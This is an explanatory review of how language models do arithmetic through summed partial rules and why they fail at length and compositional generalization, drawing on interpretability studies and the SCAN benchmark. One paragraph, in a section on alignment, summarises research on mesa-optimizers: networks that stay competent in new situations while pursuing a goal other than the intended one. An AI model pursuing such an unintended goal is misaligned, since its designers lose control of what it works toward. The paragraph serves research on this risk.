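# Heuristic ensembles and failures of length and compositional generalization in language models

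## Partial rules, general procedures and two kinds of generalization

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one piece at a time. When asked for 47 + 38, such a model will usually produce 85 without writing out any working. Researchers who have examined the inside of these models report that the answer often comes from many partial rules whose effects add up, rather than from anything resembling school arithmetic. Other researchers, who study only inputs and outputs, find that accuracy falls when numbers are longer than those in training, or when a task chains together more steps. The reliance on partial rules may explain this fall in accuracy, but testing that explanation requires some vocabulary and some caution about how much a fall in accuracy can establish.

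### How a language model produces an answer

The models discussed here are transformers, the network design behind most current language models. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or numbers. Models differ in how they split text, and *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, gives the example of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Each token becomes a vector (a long list of numbers), which a stack of layers revises step by step. The running state at each token position is called the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to this stream, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, treats this additivity as a key feature of the design.

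A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the position of the equals sign can draw on the vectors of both numbers in a sum. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, often thousands of them. A neuron holds a single number, its activation, which rises when the incoming vector fits a certain pattern. The activation scales a fixed vector that belongs to the neuron, and the MLP's output is the sum of all the scaled vectors:

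output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Here a₁ is the activation of the first neuron and v₁ is its fixed vector. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) describes the step from residual stream to logits as a linear projection, and linear projections preserve addition. Apart from a rescaling step in most full-size models, the neurons' contributions to each logit therefore add up, so one neuron can slightly raise the logits of a few answers while other neurons raise those of others. The architecture makes this way of computing easy but does not require it.

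During training, the network assigns probabilities to possible next tokens of a text, and a learning algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody programs a method of addition into the network, and any internal arrangement that predicts the training text well is sufficient for this task.

Researchers can find out which arrangement has emerged by observing the network's internal state or by intervening on it. One way to observe it is with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to test whether they contain a given piece of information, such as the last digit of the sum. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Among interventions, ablation switches off parts of the network to see which behaviour depends on them, and activation patching replaces an activation with one recorded on a different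 prompt. Researchers use such interventions to look for a circuit, the subset of parts that carries out a particular task. Labels for single neurons can mislead, because neurons often respond to unrelated inputs (*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026). For example, a neuron that responds to subtraction results between 150 and 180 may do something different in a sentence about cooking.

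### Three ways of getting a sum right

Suppose that a model's parameters encode these partial rules:

- If one number is odd and the other even, favour odd results.
- If one number ends in 2 or 7 and the other in 3 or 8, favour results that end in 0 or 5.
- If one number lies between 45 and 49 and the other between 35 and 39, favour results from 80 to 88.

Each rule adds one point to every result it favours. All of the rules apply to 47 + 38. The result 85 gets three points, while 80, 83 and 95 get two each, and no other number gets three. The rules together identify the answer, although none of them does so alone. A partial rule of this kind is called a heuristic, and a set of heuristics whose contributions are summed is a heuristic ensemble. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) call it a "bag of heuristics" in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, the study of neurons in four language models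 that made the idea well known.

The range rule does not apply to 4,738 + 2,847. The other rules do, and they favour results that end in 5. But 900 four-digit numbers end in 5, and the ensemble does not favour 7,585 over the rest. A model could learn more range rules for thousands, but it would then need another set for tens of thousands.

A general procedure is a fixed set of steps, repeated as needed, that gives the right answer for inputs of any size. Column addition is an example, since longer numbers require more repetitions but no new rules. Working from right to left, a person adds the two digits in each column and any carry, writes down the last digit of the sum, and carries the rest to the next column, until no digits or carry remain.

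Memorization differs from both heuristic ensembles and general procedures. A model that had memorized its sums would hold a table with one entry per question, which means 10,000 entries for all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and 100 million for all pairs up to 9,999. If 48 + 37 never occurred in training, the table has no entry for it, but the toy ensemble still gets it right because the same rules apply. An in-distribution test, which uses unseen short sums drawn the same way as the training data, can therefore expose memorization, but it cannot distinguish a good heuristic ensemble from a general procedure. Distinguishing them requires out-of-distribution cases, which differ from the training data in a stated way, such as having more digits.

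The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. A heuristic that applies to only two or three sums is hardly different from a few memorized entries, and column addition relies on a memorized table of the hundred sums of two single digits. Column addition is general because it reuses that table in every column. Transformers can learn this kind of reuse, at least on a small scale. Exoo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 59 (numbers wrap round to 0 after 58), in which either operand could be a variable assigned a value earlier in the input. The same MLP module performed the addition whether a number appeared directly or through a variable, and the model reached 99.6% accuracy on cases that put a variable in a position it had never occupied in training. All the sequences were 16 tokens long, so the experiment does not show whether the model could handle longer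 inputs.

Whether a network contains one coherent procedure or many local rules also matters in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask when training would produce a "mesa-optimizer" instead of a network of finely tuned heuristics. A mesa-optimizer is a network that itself searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective of its own. On their account, this is a matter of internal structure that behaviour alone cannot establish, since a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without optimizing anything. The worry is that a mesa-optimizer could stay competent in unfamiliar situations while pursuing the wrong goal. For example, an agent trained in mazes where every door was red might seek red objects.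 Hubinger and colleagues expect varied tasks to favour search, and they illustrate why with a toy model. Suppose training has P units of optimization to spend over N situations that each need their own policy, and building a network that can do x units of search when it runs uses f(x) of those units. Each situation then benefits from (P − f(x))/N + x units of optimization. As N grows, the first term, which comes from pre-tuned rules, shrinks, while x does not. Because this is a toy model and column addition does not involve search, evidence about sums bears only indirectly on when mesa-optimizers arise, but it does bear on whether ordinary training replaces local rules with a compact procedure.

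### Longer inputs and new combinations

Length generalization is correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. Compositional generalization is correct performance on new combinations, or deeper chains, of operations seen in training. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, state the conditions for testing the latter exactly. Let P be the set of basic elements, R the set of rules for combining them, and C the set of combinations. The test must satisfy

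C(train) ∩ C(test) = ∅, P(test) ⊆ P(train), R(test) ⊆ R(train)

In a test of compositional generalization, training has covered every element and rule in the test, but none of the test's combinations. Length and compositional generalization overlap in practice, since a longer input is nearly always also a new combination.

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced an early and widely used test of both. Its dataset, SCAN, contains 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions. "Jump thrice" becomes three jumps, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, done four times. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a command word by word, in 180 configurations. When they trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best configuration got 99.8% of the rest right.

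For the length split, Lake and Baroni trained the networks on all commands that need up to 22 actions and tested them on those that need 24 to 48. The best configuration on this split scored 20.8%, and the one that did best across all the experiments scored 13.8%. Most of the correct outputs were among the shortest test sequences.

The added-primitive split tests whether networks can combine a new word with familiar ones. Training included every command for walking, running and looking, but "jump" only on its own. The networks then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice" and "jump opposite left and run twice". The best accuracy was 1.2%, even though the lone "jump" command made up about a tenth of all training presentations. With 8 composed "jump" commands in training, accuracy on the others rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it rose to 88.4%. Someone who understands "twice" doesn't need these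 extra examples, and such gradual improvement would be expected if the networks learned rules that each cover a limited range of commands. The evidence is suggestive at most, because Lake and Baroni did not identify a mechanism that produced the improvement.

Scores on SCAN since then have ranged from zero to nearly perfect, depending on the training data and on how the model writes its answer. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) still reports zero on the "jump" split for plain two-layer transformers. But Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, raised small transformers from about 3% or less to as much as 93% by adding 90 invented verbs to the training data. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, kept changing the meanings of words during training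 and got error rates below 1% on the "jump" split, although their benchmark tests covered new words and not new sentence structures.

Length generalization has proved harder for models that write the action sequence directly. Fu and Liu fine-tuned two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on the length split, and they scored 18.4% and 11.9%. Further training by reinforcement learning, with rewards for the final output, brought the scores to between 18.5% and 23.4%. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reached 99.7% with an older model by having it break each command into smaller ones and solve those in order, compared with 16.2% using ordinary worked examples. However, their prompts supplied the decomposition, and the model wrote repetitions in shorthand ("LOOK" * 2) for a script to expand, so in the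 main test it did not have to produce the long sequences itself.

### From a mechanism to particular errors

To test whether partial rules explain failures of generalization, researchers first identify a mechanism that a model uses on short inputs. They then predict the specific errors this mechanism would cause on other inputs and check whether the model makes them. For sums, the proposed mechanism is a heuristic ensemble. For multi-step tasks, it is often subgraph matching, in which the model recalls fragments of calculations seen in training instead of carrying out the whole calculation.

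The toy ensemble shows how specific the predictions can be. On 4,738 + 2,847, it should produce answers that end in 5 but have wrong leading digits. If an ablation removes its range rule, it should confuse 85 with 75 or 95, but never with 84. An answer of 758 to the first problem would suggest a different fault, in which the model stops writing one digit too early.

A drop in accuracy alone does not distinguish among such causes. When Lake and Baroni reran SCAN's length split, for example, forcing each network to continue until its output had the correct length, the best configuration's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. Much of what had looked like a failure to combine commands was a failure to stop at the right point. Even so, accuracy fell from about 96% on sequences of 24 actions to 23% on sequences of 48. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) identifies a further cause,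 which is that the split tests an unfamiliar template as well as unfamiliar lengths. A command such as "walk around left thrice" needs 24 actions by itself, so the 22-action limit on training examples excludes that whole template, and roughly 80% of the test items contain it.

High accuracy can also mislead, because the overall score doesn't show the pattern of errors. When "turn left" replaced "jump" as the command shown only in isolation, the networks reached 90% accuracy, probably because the turning action still occurred inside many other commands. But in a typical run, all 45 errors were on conjunctions containing plain "turn left" or "turn left thrice". For example, the network handled "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". A procedure that combined the meanings of the parts would be unlikely to fail in this pattern.

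The three links also have to hold for the same model working in the same way, which is hard to arrange because researchers tend to look for mechanisms where they are easiest to isolate. Nikankin and colleagues, for instance, chose sums in which every number, including the result, was a single token, so the model produced its whole answer in one step. Many longer results span several tokens and take several steps to produce, and the circuit that handles the short sums may not be the one that fails on the long ones.

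## How models answer short sums by adding up partial rules

Most of the evidence for heuristic ensembles comes from Nikankin and colleagues' study of four pre-trained models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their running example is the prompt "226 − 68 =", which Llama3-8B completes with 158. They asked which parts of the model produce this answer, what each part responds to, and whether the parts together amount to a procedure.

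### Finding the circuit behind 226 − 68

Nikankin and colleagues began with activation patching. While the model worked on "226 − 68 =", they replaced the output of one attention head or one MLP layer with the version stored from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If that part matters, 158 should become less probable and 38, the answer to the other prompt, more probable. They scored each replacement with

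E = ½ × [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ]

where P is a probability before the replacement and P\* the same probability after it. A replacement that doubles the probability of 38 and halves that of 158 scores 1. The researchers used 100 prompts for each of the four basic operations, all of which the model had answered correctly.

Few attention heads had much effect. Three mattered for every operation, and each copied information to the equals sign from the first number, the operator or the second number. Addition, subtraction and division needed six heads each, and multiplication needed twenty. The MLP layers did most of the remaining computation. The first MLP layer added detail to the representation of each number separately. One of its neurons responded to numbers near 17 or 170, and another to numbers that end in 8. The middle and late MLP layers then worked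 at the equals sign. A probe could reliably read the answer only at that position and from layer 16 of 32 onwards, which suggests that the later MLP layers produce it.

To check that these parts were sufficient, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activations of everything outside the circuit with their averages. They divided the logit of the correct answer by the highest logit of any token, and rescaled the result so that the intact model scores 1 and a model with every part averaged out scores 0. On this measure, called faithfulness, the circuit scored 0.96 on average and 0.90 on multiplication, its weakest operation. Faithfulness is only a proxy for accuracy, since a circuit can score close to 1 even when a wrong number has a slightly higher logit than the right one.

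### What single neurons respond to

An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons, so the same patching method also works on individual neurons. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or roughly 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough for high faithfulness. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it, so Nikankin and colleagues treated addition, subtraction, multiplication and division as four separate circuits at the neuron level.

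The researchers mapped each important neuron's activation over pairs of numbers from 0 to 300. Many of the maps showed recognizable patterns. Neuron 12,439 in layer 24, for instance, is highly active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. The researchers also translated each neuron's fixed vector into logits, a technique called the logit lens, to see which number tokens the neuron makes more likely. For this neuron, they were also the numbers between 150 and 180. On 226 − 68, it therefore makes the correct answer, 158, slightly more likely, but it does the same for 157 and 171, so other neurons have to distinguish between them.

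A neuron of this kind implements what Nikankin and colleagues call a direct heuristic. Its activation depends on both numbers, and its vector raises the logits of plausible results. In an indirect heuristic, the neuron's activation depends on only one number, and its vector often carries a feature for later layers to use, such as whether the first number is even, instead of raising the logits of particular results. Nikankin and colleagues sorted the heuristics into five types.

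| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | Result between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | A number or the result leaves a given remainder | First number is even |
| Digit pattern | Certain digits stand in certain places | A number with 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
| Identical operands | Both numbers are the same | In subtraction, raises 0 |
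| Multi-result | The answer belongs to a small, unrelated set (division only) | Raises 4, 5 and 7 |

A program then assigned the labels. For example, 4,216 subtractions with numbers from 0 to 300 meet the condition "result between 150 and 180". For each neuron, the program ranked all subtractions by how strongly the neuron contributed to the correct answer, took the top 4,216, and assigned the label if at least 60% of them met the condition. A neuron could receive several labels. In Llama3-8B, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation received at least one. That share is impressive, but with a 60% threshold, some of these neurons may match their rule only loosely. Nikankin and colleagues also chose the types of heuristic by looking at activation maps, and they acknowledge that people tend to impose their own abstractions on a model.

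### Switching the rules off

The labels could describe the neurons correctly without explaining the model's answers, so Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments. In one, they switched off every neuron with a given label and compared 100 prompts that meet the label's condition with 100 that do not. Switching off the neurons for "the first number is even", for example, should reduce accuracy more on 226 − 68 than on 227 − 68. Across heuristics, accuracy on the matching prompts fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and accuracy on the others fell by less. It didn't fall further on the matching prompts because some neurons fail to respond to many of the prompts they should, and because the model uses several heuristics on every prompt, so the remaining ones still favour the right answer.

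In the other experiment, the researchers listed the heuristics that should apply to each prompt, using only its two numbers and the correct result, and then switched off the neurons that best fit those heuristics. Accuracy dropped far more than when they switched off the same number of random neurons from heuristics that should not apply. This held in all four models, most clearly in the two Llama models.

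A model that fails on only some sums after ablation could still be following a procedure. Someone doing column addition who could no longer carry would also get some sums wrong and others right. But column addition never checks whether the first number is even or the result lies between 150 and 180, so the ablations do count against it. The model could still be using a more systematic method that works with remainders and rough sizes.

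The same approach partly explains wrong answers. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The heuristic neurons' total contribution to the logit of the correct answer was slightly lower on the failed prompts, even though more of these neurons applied to them on average. This ruled out the team's first suspicion, that too few heuristics covered the failed prompts. The difference in contribution is small and based on 100 prompts. It also reflects support for the correct answer only, whereas the model's choice depends on how that answer's logit compares with those of other answers.

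### How the ensemble develops in training

A network could switch methods during training. Small transformers trained on modular addition sometimes do this long after they have fitted their training examples, which is called grokking. Nikankin and colleagues looked for such a switch in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies saved at many stages of training. They examined a copy every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to step 143,000, the last.

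The ensemble grew gradually over training, as more of the final heuristic neurons took on their final labels. At each stage, the neurons that already had their final labels accounted for 79% of the heuristics' total contribution on average, so the heuristics that later disappeared had been less important. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer for each prompt reduced accuracy on previously correct prompts to nearly zero at every stage, so it is unlikely that a competing mechanism could have taken over.

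This is good evidence that no replacement took place in Pythia-6.9B after step 23,000, but the model is a poor test case because it was weak at arithmetic. Even at the end of training, it solved only 30% of the additions, 27% of the multiplications and 4% of the subtractions. It solved 75% of the divisions, largely because half of the permitted ones have the answer 0. Llama3-8B got 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right. Perhaps a replacement happens before a model reaches that level, and Pythia-6.9B never got far enough.

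### Waves, helices and parallel paths

Other studies describe addition in language models in more algorithmic terms. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260. The model answered 99.74% of unseen sums correctly. They then measured how much each layer contributed to the score of every possible answer to "Put together 15 and 93". Plotted along the number line, the contributions looked like waves. One MLP layer gave higher scores to all even numbers, another layer to numbers with the right last digit, and most layers to numbers near 108, the correct answer.

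A wave with period T that peaks at the right answer adds

cos(2π(n − 108) / T)

to the logit of the number n. Suppose that a model adds three such waves with equal weight, with periods 2, 10 and 520. The number 108 then gets 3 points and 107 gets about 0.8, but 118 gets 2.99. The short waves separate 108 from its neighbours but not from 98 or 118, and the long wave barely does so. A model that works like this should often be wrong by exactly 10 and seldom by 1. When Zhou and colleagues tested models without fine-tuning them, 93% of GPT-J's errors were multiples of 10, as were all the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

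They also filtered waves out of the layers' outputs in GPT-2-XL and measured accuracy on sums:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long (rough size) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short (remainders) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without long waves in the MLPs, the model was typically off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in attention, it missed by less than 6. The explanation predicts both kinds of error. Internal features that vary in such waves are called Fourier features, after the mathematical technique that breaks a signal into waves.

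These features seem to come from ordinary pre-training on text. GPT-2-XL trained on sums from scratch did not develop them. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters, reached only 54% from scratch, but 100% in all five runs when it was given the pre-trained model's number vectors and these were held fixed.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, went further and proposed a method of calculation. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In each model, they found that a linear transformation of the following list of values approximates the internal vector for a number a:

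a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, and the first entry places it on a line. A circle stretched along a line is a helix, which gives the structure its name. Patching this nine-value approximation into GPT-J in place of the real vector raised the logit of the correct answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real vector and 3.1 for a polynomial with as many terms. The model therefore uses most of the information that the helix captures.

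Numbers on a circle can be added by rotation. On the circle with period 10, the number 47 sits at seven tenths of a turn and 38 at eight tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends at the position for 5, the last digit of 85. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name that earlier work had given to a similar method in small networks. In GPT-J, they traced it through four stages:

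1. The model represents each number as a helix.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits.

The third stage is central to the algorithm but has the weakest evidence. Rotation could rely on the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this calculation in the model. They showed that a helix for the sum appears and that later layers use it, but not how the model computes it. The helix for the sum also had less causal influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

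*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a third account, tracing how internal features influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. For 36 + 59, the model uses two parallel paths. One estimates the sum from rough sizes, for example by adding something near 40 to something near 60, and arrives at about 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a feature for 6 and 9 makes answers that end in 5 more likely. Together they give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5. No carry passes from the units to the tens, because the estimate already includes it. The method works only if the estimate is within 5 of the true sum, which allows an error of about 5% for 95 but less than 0.1% for a sum such as 7,585.

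### Whether the accounts conflict

These studies partly answer different questions. A heuristic label describes which inputs activate a neuron and which answers the neuron promotes. The Fourier and helix accounts describe how the model stores the numbers that the neuron takes as input. A neuron that takes its input from the circle with period 2 will be active on even results, and Nikankin and colleagues' program would label it a remainder heuristic. A neuron that takes its input from a long wave will be active over an interval, and may be labelled a range heuristic. Claude's two paths resemble a range rule and a table of last digits. Consistent with this reading, Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as part of a wider mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock algorithm may be "one method of an ensemble".

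*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) provides further support by applying the same labelling program to Llama-3-8B. Among the late neurons that the model uses for addition, 808 responded to digit patterns in the result, 596 to its remainder and 387 to its range. The most common label for a single operand fitted only 222. Most of these neurons therefore respond to properties of the sum, so the network must have combined the two numbers. The list of heuristics does not explain how it did so, whereas rotation on circles would.

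Nikankin and colleagues describe the heuristics as unrelated rules, each memorized separately, but if the Clock algorithm is right, neurons with the same period are parts of one calculation that applies to every pair of numbers. The most direct evidence so far comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), although they did not set out to settle this question. They studied Llama-3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 1 to 100 and on questions such as "what month is six months after August?". In layer 18, they found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that do much of the adding. Switching them off cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the MLP cut it only to 86%.

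The 28 neurons fall into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from an interpretability company involved in the study, illustrates the method with 6 + 8. One group computes that the sum is even, another that it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and another that it ends in 4. Each neuron in a group adds its own vector, and the total points to the right position on the circle, so no single neuron needs to encode the answer.

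Two of the neurons show how similar the accounts can be. One is active when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers make an even sum. Each can be described individually as a "remainder heuristic", but their outputs point in opposite directions along the same line, so they work as a pair. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just these two neurons, probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers with the wrong parity.

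The same neurons also add numbers in questions that aren't written as arithmetic. For "six months after August", the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then turns 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the model's state from this question into an unrelated addition prompt, and the model tended to answer 14. Even for month questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October" (where the sum is 30), the copied state gave the correct sum in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to the right month.

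This evidence favours a mixed picture in which each group does small, regular calculations and the model adds up the results from the ensemble of groups. But the evidence comes from one layer of one model. To steer the model by moving its state around the circles, Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, which suggests that other parts also contribute. Models also differ in which components handle remainders. In Zhou and colleagues' GPT-2-XL, attention did most of the computation on remainders, whereas in Llama-3.1-8B these MLP neurons do. The picture is similarly uncertain for Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, describes many independent local rules, but its evidence does not rule out a compact algorithm alongside them.

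Calculating on circles is more systematic than using a list of rules, but it is not a general procedure. Two numbers that differ by 100 occupy the same position on every circle with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Consistent with this, when Feucht and colleagues copied the state for 14 into an addition prompt, the probability of 114 rose too. To distinguish such numbers, the model needs a longer period or a precise enough representation of size, much as the toy ensemble for 47 + 38 needed new range rules for larger numbers.

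The accounts may also agree on why answers go wrong. In *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, Štefánik and colleagues found that models from different families share wave-like representations of numbers, and that accuracy depends on how closely a model's representation of its answer follows the expected waves. A distorted wave would give the right answer less support without removing any rule. This fits Nikankin and colleagues' finding that models still use plenty of heuristics on the prompts they fail, but slightly weaker ones. Nobody has tested the two ideas on the same prompts.

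### The same sum in words and code

If the neurons perform arithmetic, they should do so however a question is phrased. Naganna and colleagues gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. Format made a large difference to multiplication, where Llama-3-8B scored 75% with symbols, 97% with code and 65% with word problems. The researchers listed the most important late neurons for each format and kept those on all three lists. For addition and subtraction, when they averaged out the other late neurons, the shared neurons from lists of 100 to 500 per layer preserved nearly all of the model's support for the correct answer. Removing the shared neurons caused a rapid loss of that support, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

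Naganna and colleagues then took calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80 to 85% of the multiplications. They conclude that both formats use the same circuit and that the failures come from the circuit's state. The claim of a shared circuit is well supported. The claim about the failures is harder to judge, because the copied activations come from the point where the model already has the answer. Correcting the output this way shows that the rest of the model can use a finished answer, but not what went wrong earlier.

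The labels were also less consistent across formats than the neurons. Only 54% of the shared addition neurons had exactly the same set of labels in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 31%. Partial overlap was much higher, so most neurons kept some of their labels.

### What single-token sums leave out

None of these experiments tested length generalization. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers between 0 and 300, and results had to fit in a single token, which limited them to 1,000 in the Llama models and 520 in the other two. Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums went no higher than 99 + 99, and Naganna and colleagues' results went no higher than 999. The models therefore never had to line up the digits of two long numbers or pass a carry from one token to the next.

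How a model splits numbers into tokens may determine which mechanism it learns. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their analysis might lead to different conclusions for models that give each digit its own token, because the methods people use for arithmetic also depend on separating the digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark similarly say that Google's Gemma-2-9B, which also gives each digit its own token, must have some additional method of combining the digits.

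*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports experiments on models trained from scratch on addition. When numbers span several tokens, a model has to compute each token of the answer as a sum modulo 1,000, and circular representations emerge. When every number is a single token, several strategies work, and which representation appears depends on the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters in training. Single-token sums therefore constrain the mechanism least, even though they make neurons easiest to study. Models that write answers in pieces usually produce the leading digits first, so they must also anticipate any carry from digits they have not yet reached, for instance by looking one digit ahead.

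## A carry rule that predicts which additions fail

Language models write from left to right, so a model that gives each digit its own token must write the first digit of 147 + 255 before the others. That digit depends on the last column because of a cascading carry, in which one carry causes another. The units add up to 12 and carry 1 into the tens. This raises the tens from 9 to 10, which carries 1 into the hundreds and makes the answer 402.

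Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed that language models handle carries by looking only one column ahead. This proposal predicts which sums models should get wrong, so it allows a more direct test of whether a heuristic causes particular errors than most of the neuron studies, which aimed to explain how models get short sums right.

### Looking one column ahead

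Number the columns from the right, starting with 0 for the units. When a model adds k numbers, let tᵢ be the sum of the k digits in column i, and let cᵢ be the carry into that column, with c₀ = 0. Exact addition then works as follows:

Tᵢ = tᵢ + cᵢ

sᵢ = Tᵢ mod 10

cᵢ₊₁ = ⌊Tᵢ / 10⌋

Here sᵢ is the digit to write in column i, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. Each carry depends on the one before it, so the first digit of the answer can depend on every column.

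The lookahead rule replaces the exact carry with an estimate based on the next column alone. Without looking further, a model cannot know what carry that column will receive. It could be as low as 0 or as high as

c_max = ⌊9k / 10⌋

which is 1 for two numbers and 3 for four. The estimated carry into column i is therefore one of two values:

⌊tᵢ₋₁ / 10⌋ or ⌊(tᵢ₋₁ + c_max) / 10⌋

If the two values are equal, the next column settles the matter. If they differ, the rule picks one at random, with equal chances.

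For 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13. Both ⌊13/10⌋ and ⌊14/10⌋ are 1, so the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which is correct. For 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9. Since ⌊9/10⌋ = 0 and ⌊10/10⌋ = 1, the first digit comes out as 3 or 4 with equal probability. With two numbers, 9 is the only column sum that makes the carry ambiguous.

### Where the errors fall

The rule came from a probing experiment on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which both write one digit per token. Baeumel and colleagues trained linear probes on the models' internal states just before the models wrote the first digit of a three-digit sum. The probes recovered the first digit with high accuracy and the middle digit less well. For the last digit, their accuracy stayed below 24% in every layer, compared with about 10% for guessing. Baeumel and colleagues concluded that the models disregard the last column at this point.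 This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the carry depends only on whether the last column reaches 10, and a model could represent that without representing the exact digit.

The researchers then wrote five sets of 100 additions that cover the possible carry situations. The table gives the share of first digits each model got right.

| Situation | Example | Lookahead rule | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
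| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No carry, tens sum below 9 | 231 + 124 | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Units carry, but tens do not | 236 + 125 | Correct | 100% | 99% |
| Tens carry directly | 252 + 163 | Correct | 100% | 99% |
| Tens sum is 9, units carry | 246 + 155 | Guess | 77% | 81% |
| Tens sum is 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | Guess | 71% | 86% |

Nearly all the errors fall in the two situations where the rule yields only a guess. In the last row, 256 + 142 involves no carrying, so a person who found carrying difficult would have no trouble with it. The rule still predicts errors there, and both models make them.

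The models' difficulty seems to depend on the tens digits adding up to 9, and not just on closeness to a round number. A model with only a rough sense of size could make the same errors, because 56 + 42 is 98 and a slightly high estimate would put it over 100. But it should also struggle with 246 + 149 and 252 + 153, because 46 + 49 is 95 and 52 + 53 is 105. The lookahead rule gets the first digit of both sums right, because their tens digits add up to 8 and 10 respectively. If Baeumel and colleagues drew their problems at random, about a fifth of those in the second and third rows were of this kind, and neither model made more than one error in either row.

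The rule is worse at predicting how often the models fail. A method that ignored the units column could not distinguish the last two rows of the table, so it would average about 50% across them however often it carried. For example, if it carried in 70% of these cases, it would get about 70% right in one row and 30% in the other. Mistral averages 74% and Gemma 83.5%, so both must make some use of the units column. They use the digits one column ahead reliably but those two columns ahead unreliably.

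When a model gets the first digit of a sum wrong, the later digits can still bring the answer close to the correct one. According to the November 2025 version of the paper by Baeumel and colleagues, a model that wrongly starts 246 + 155 (which is 401) with a 3 tends to write 391, not 301. One that wrongly starts 256 + 142 (which is 398) with a 4 tends to write 400.

### What the average accuracies add

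Baeumel and colleagues also used the rule to predict overall accuracy on the first digit. With two numbers, a column sum can take 19 values, from 0 to 18, and the rule has to guess at only one of them. They calculated

(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 = 97.4%

On 5,000 sums given without a worked example, Gemma got 97.12% of first digits right and Mistral 94.60%. With one worked example in the prompt, they got 98.04% and 97.46%. Baeumel and colleagues call the match with the prediction almost exact.

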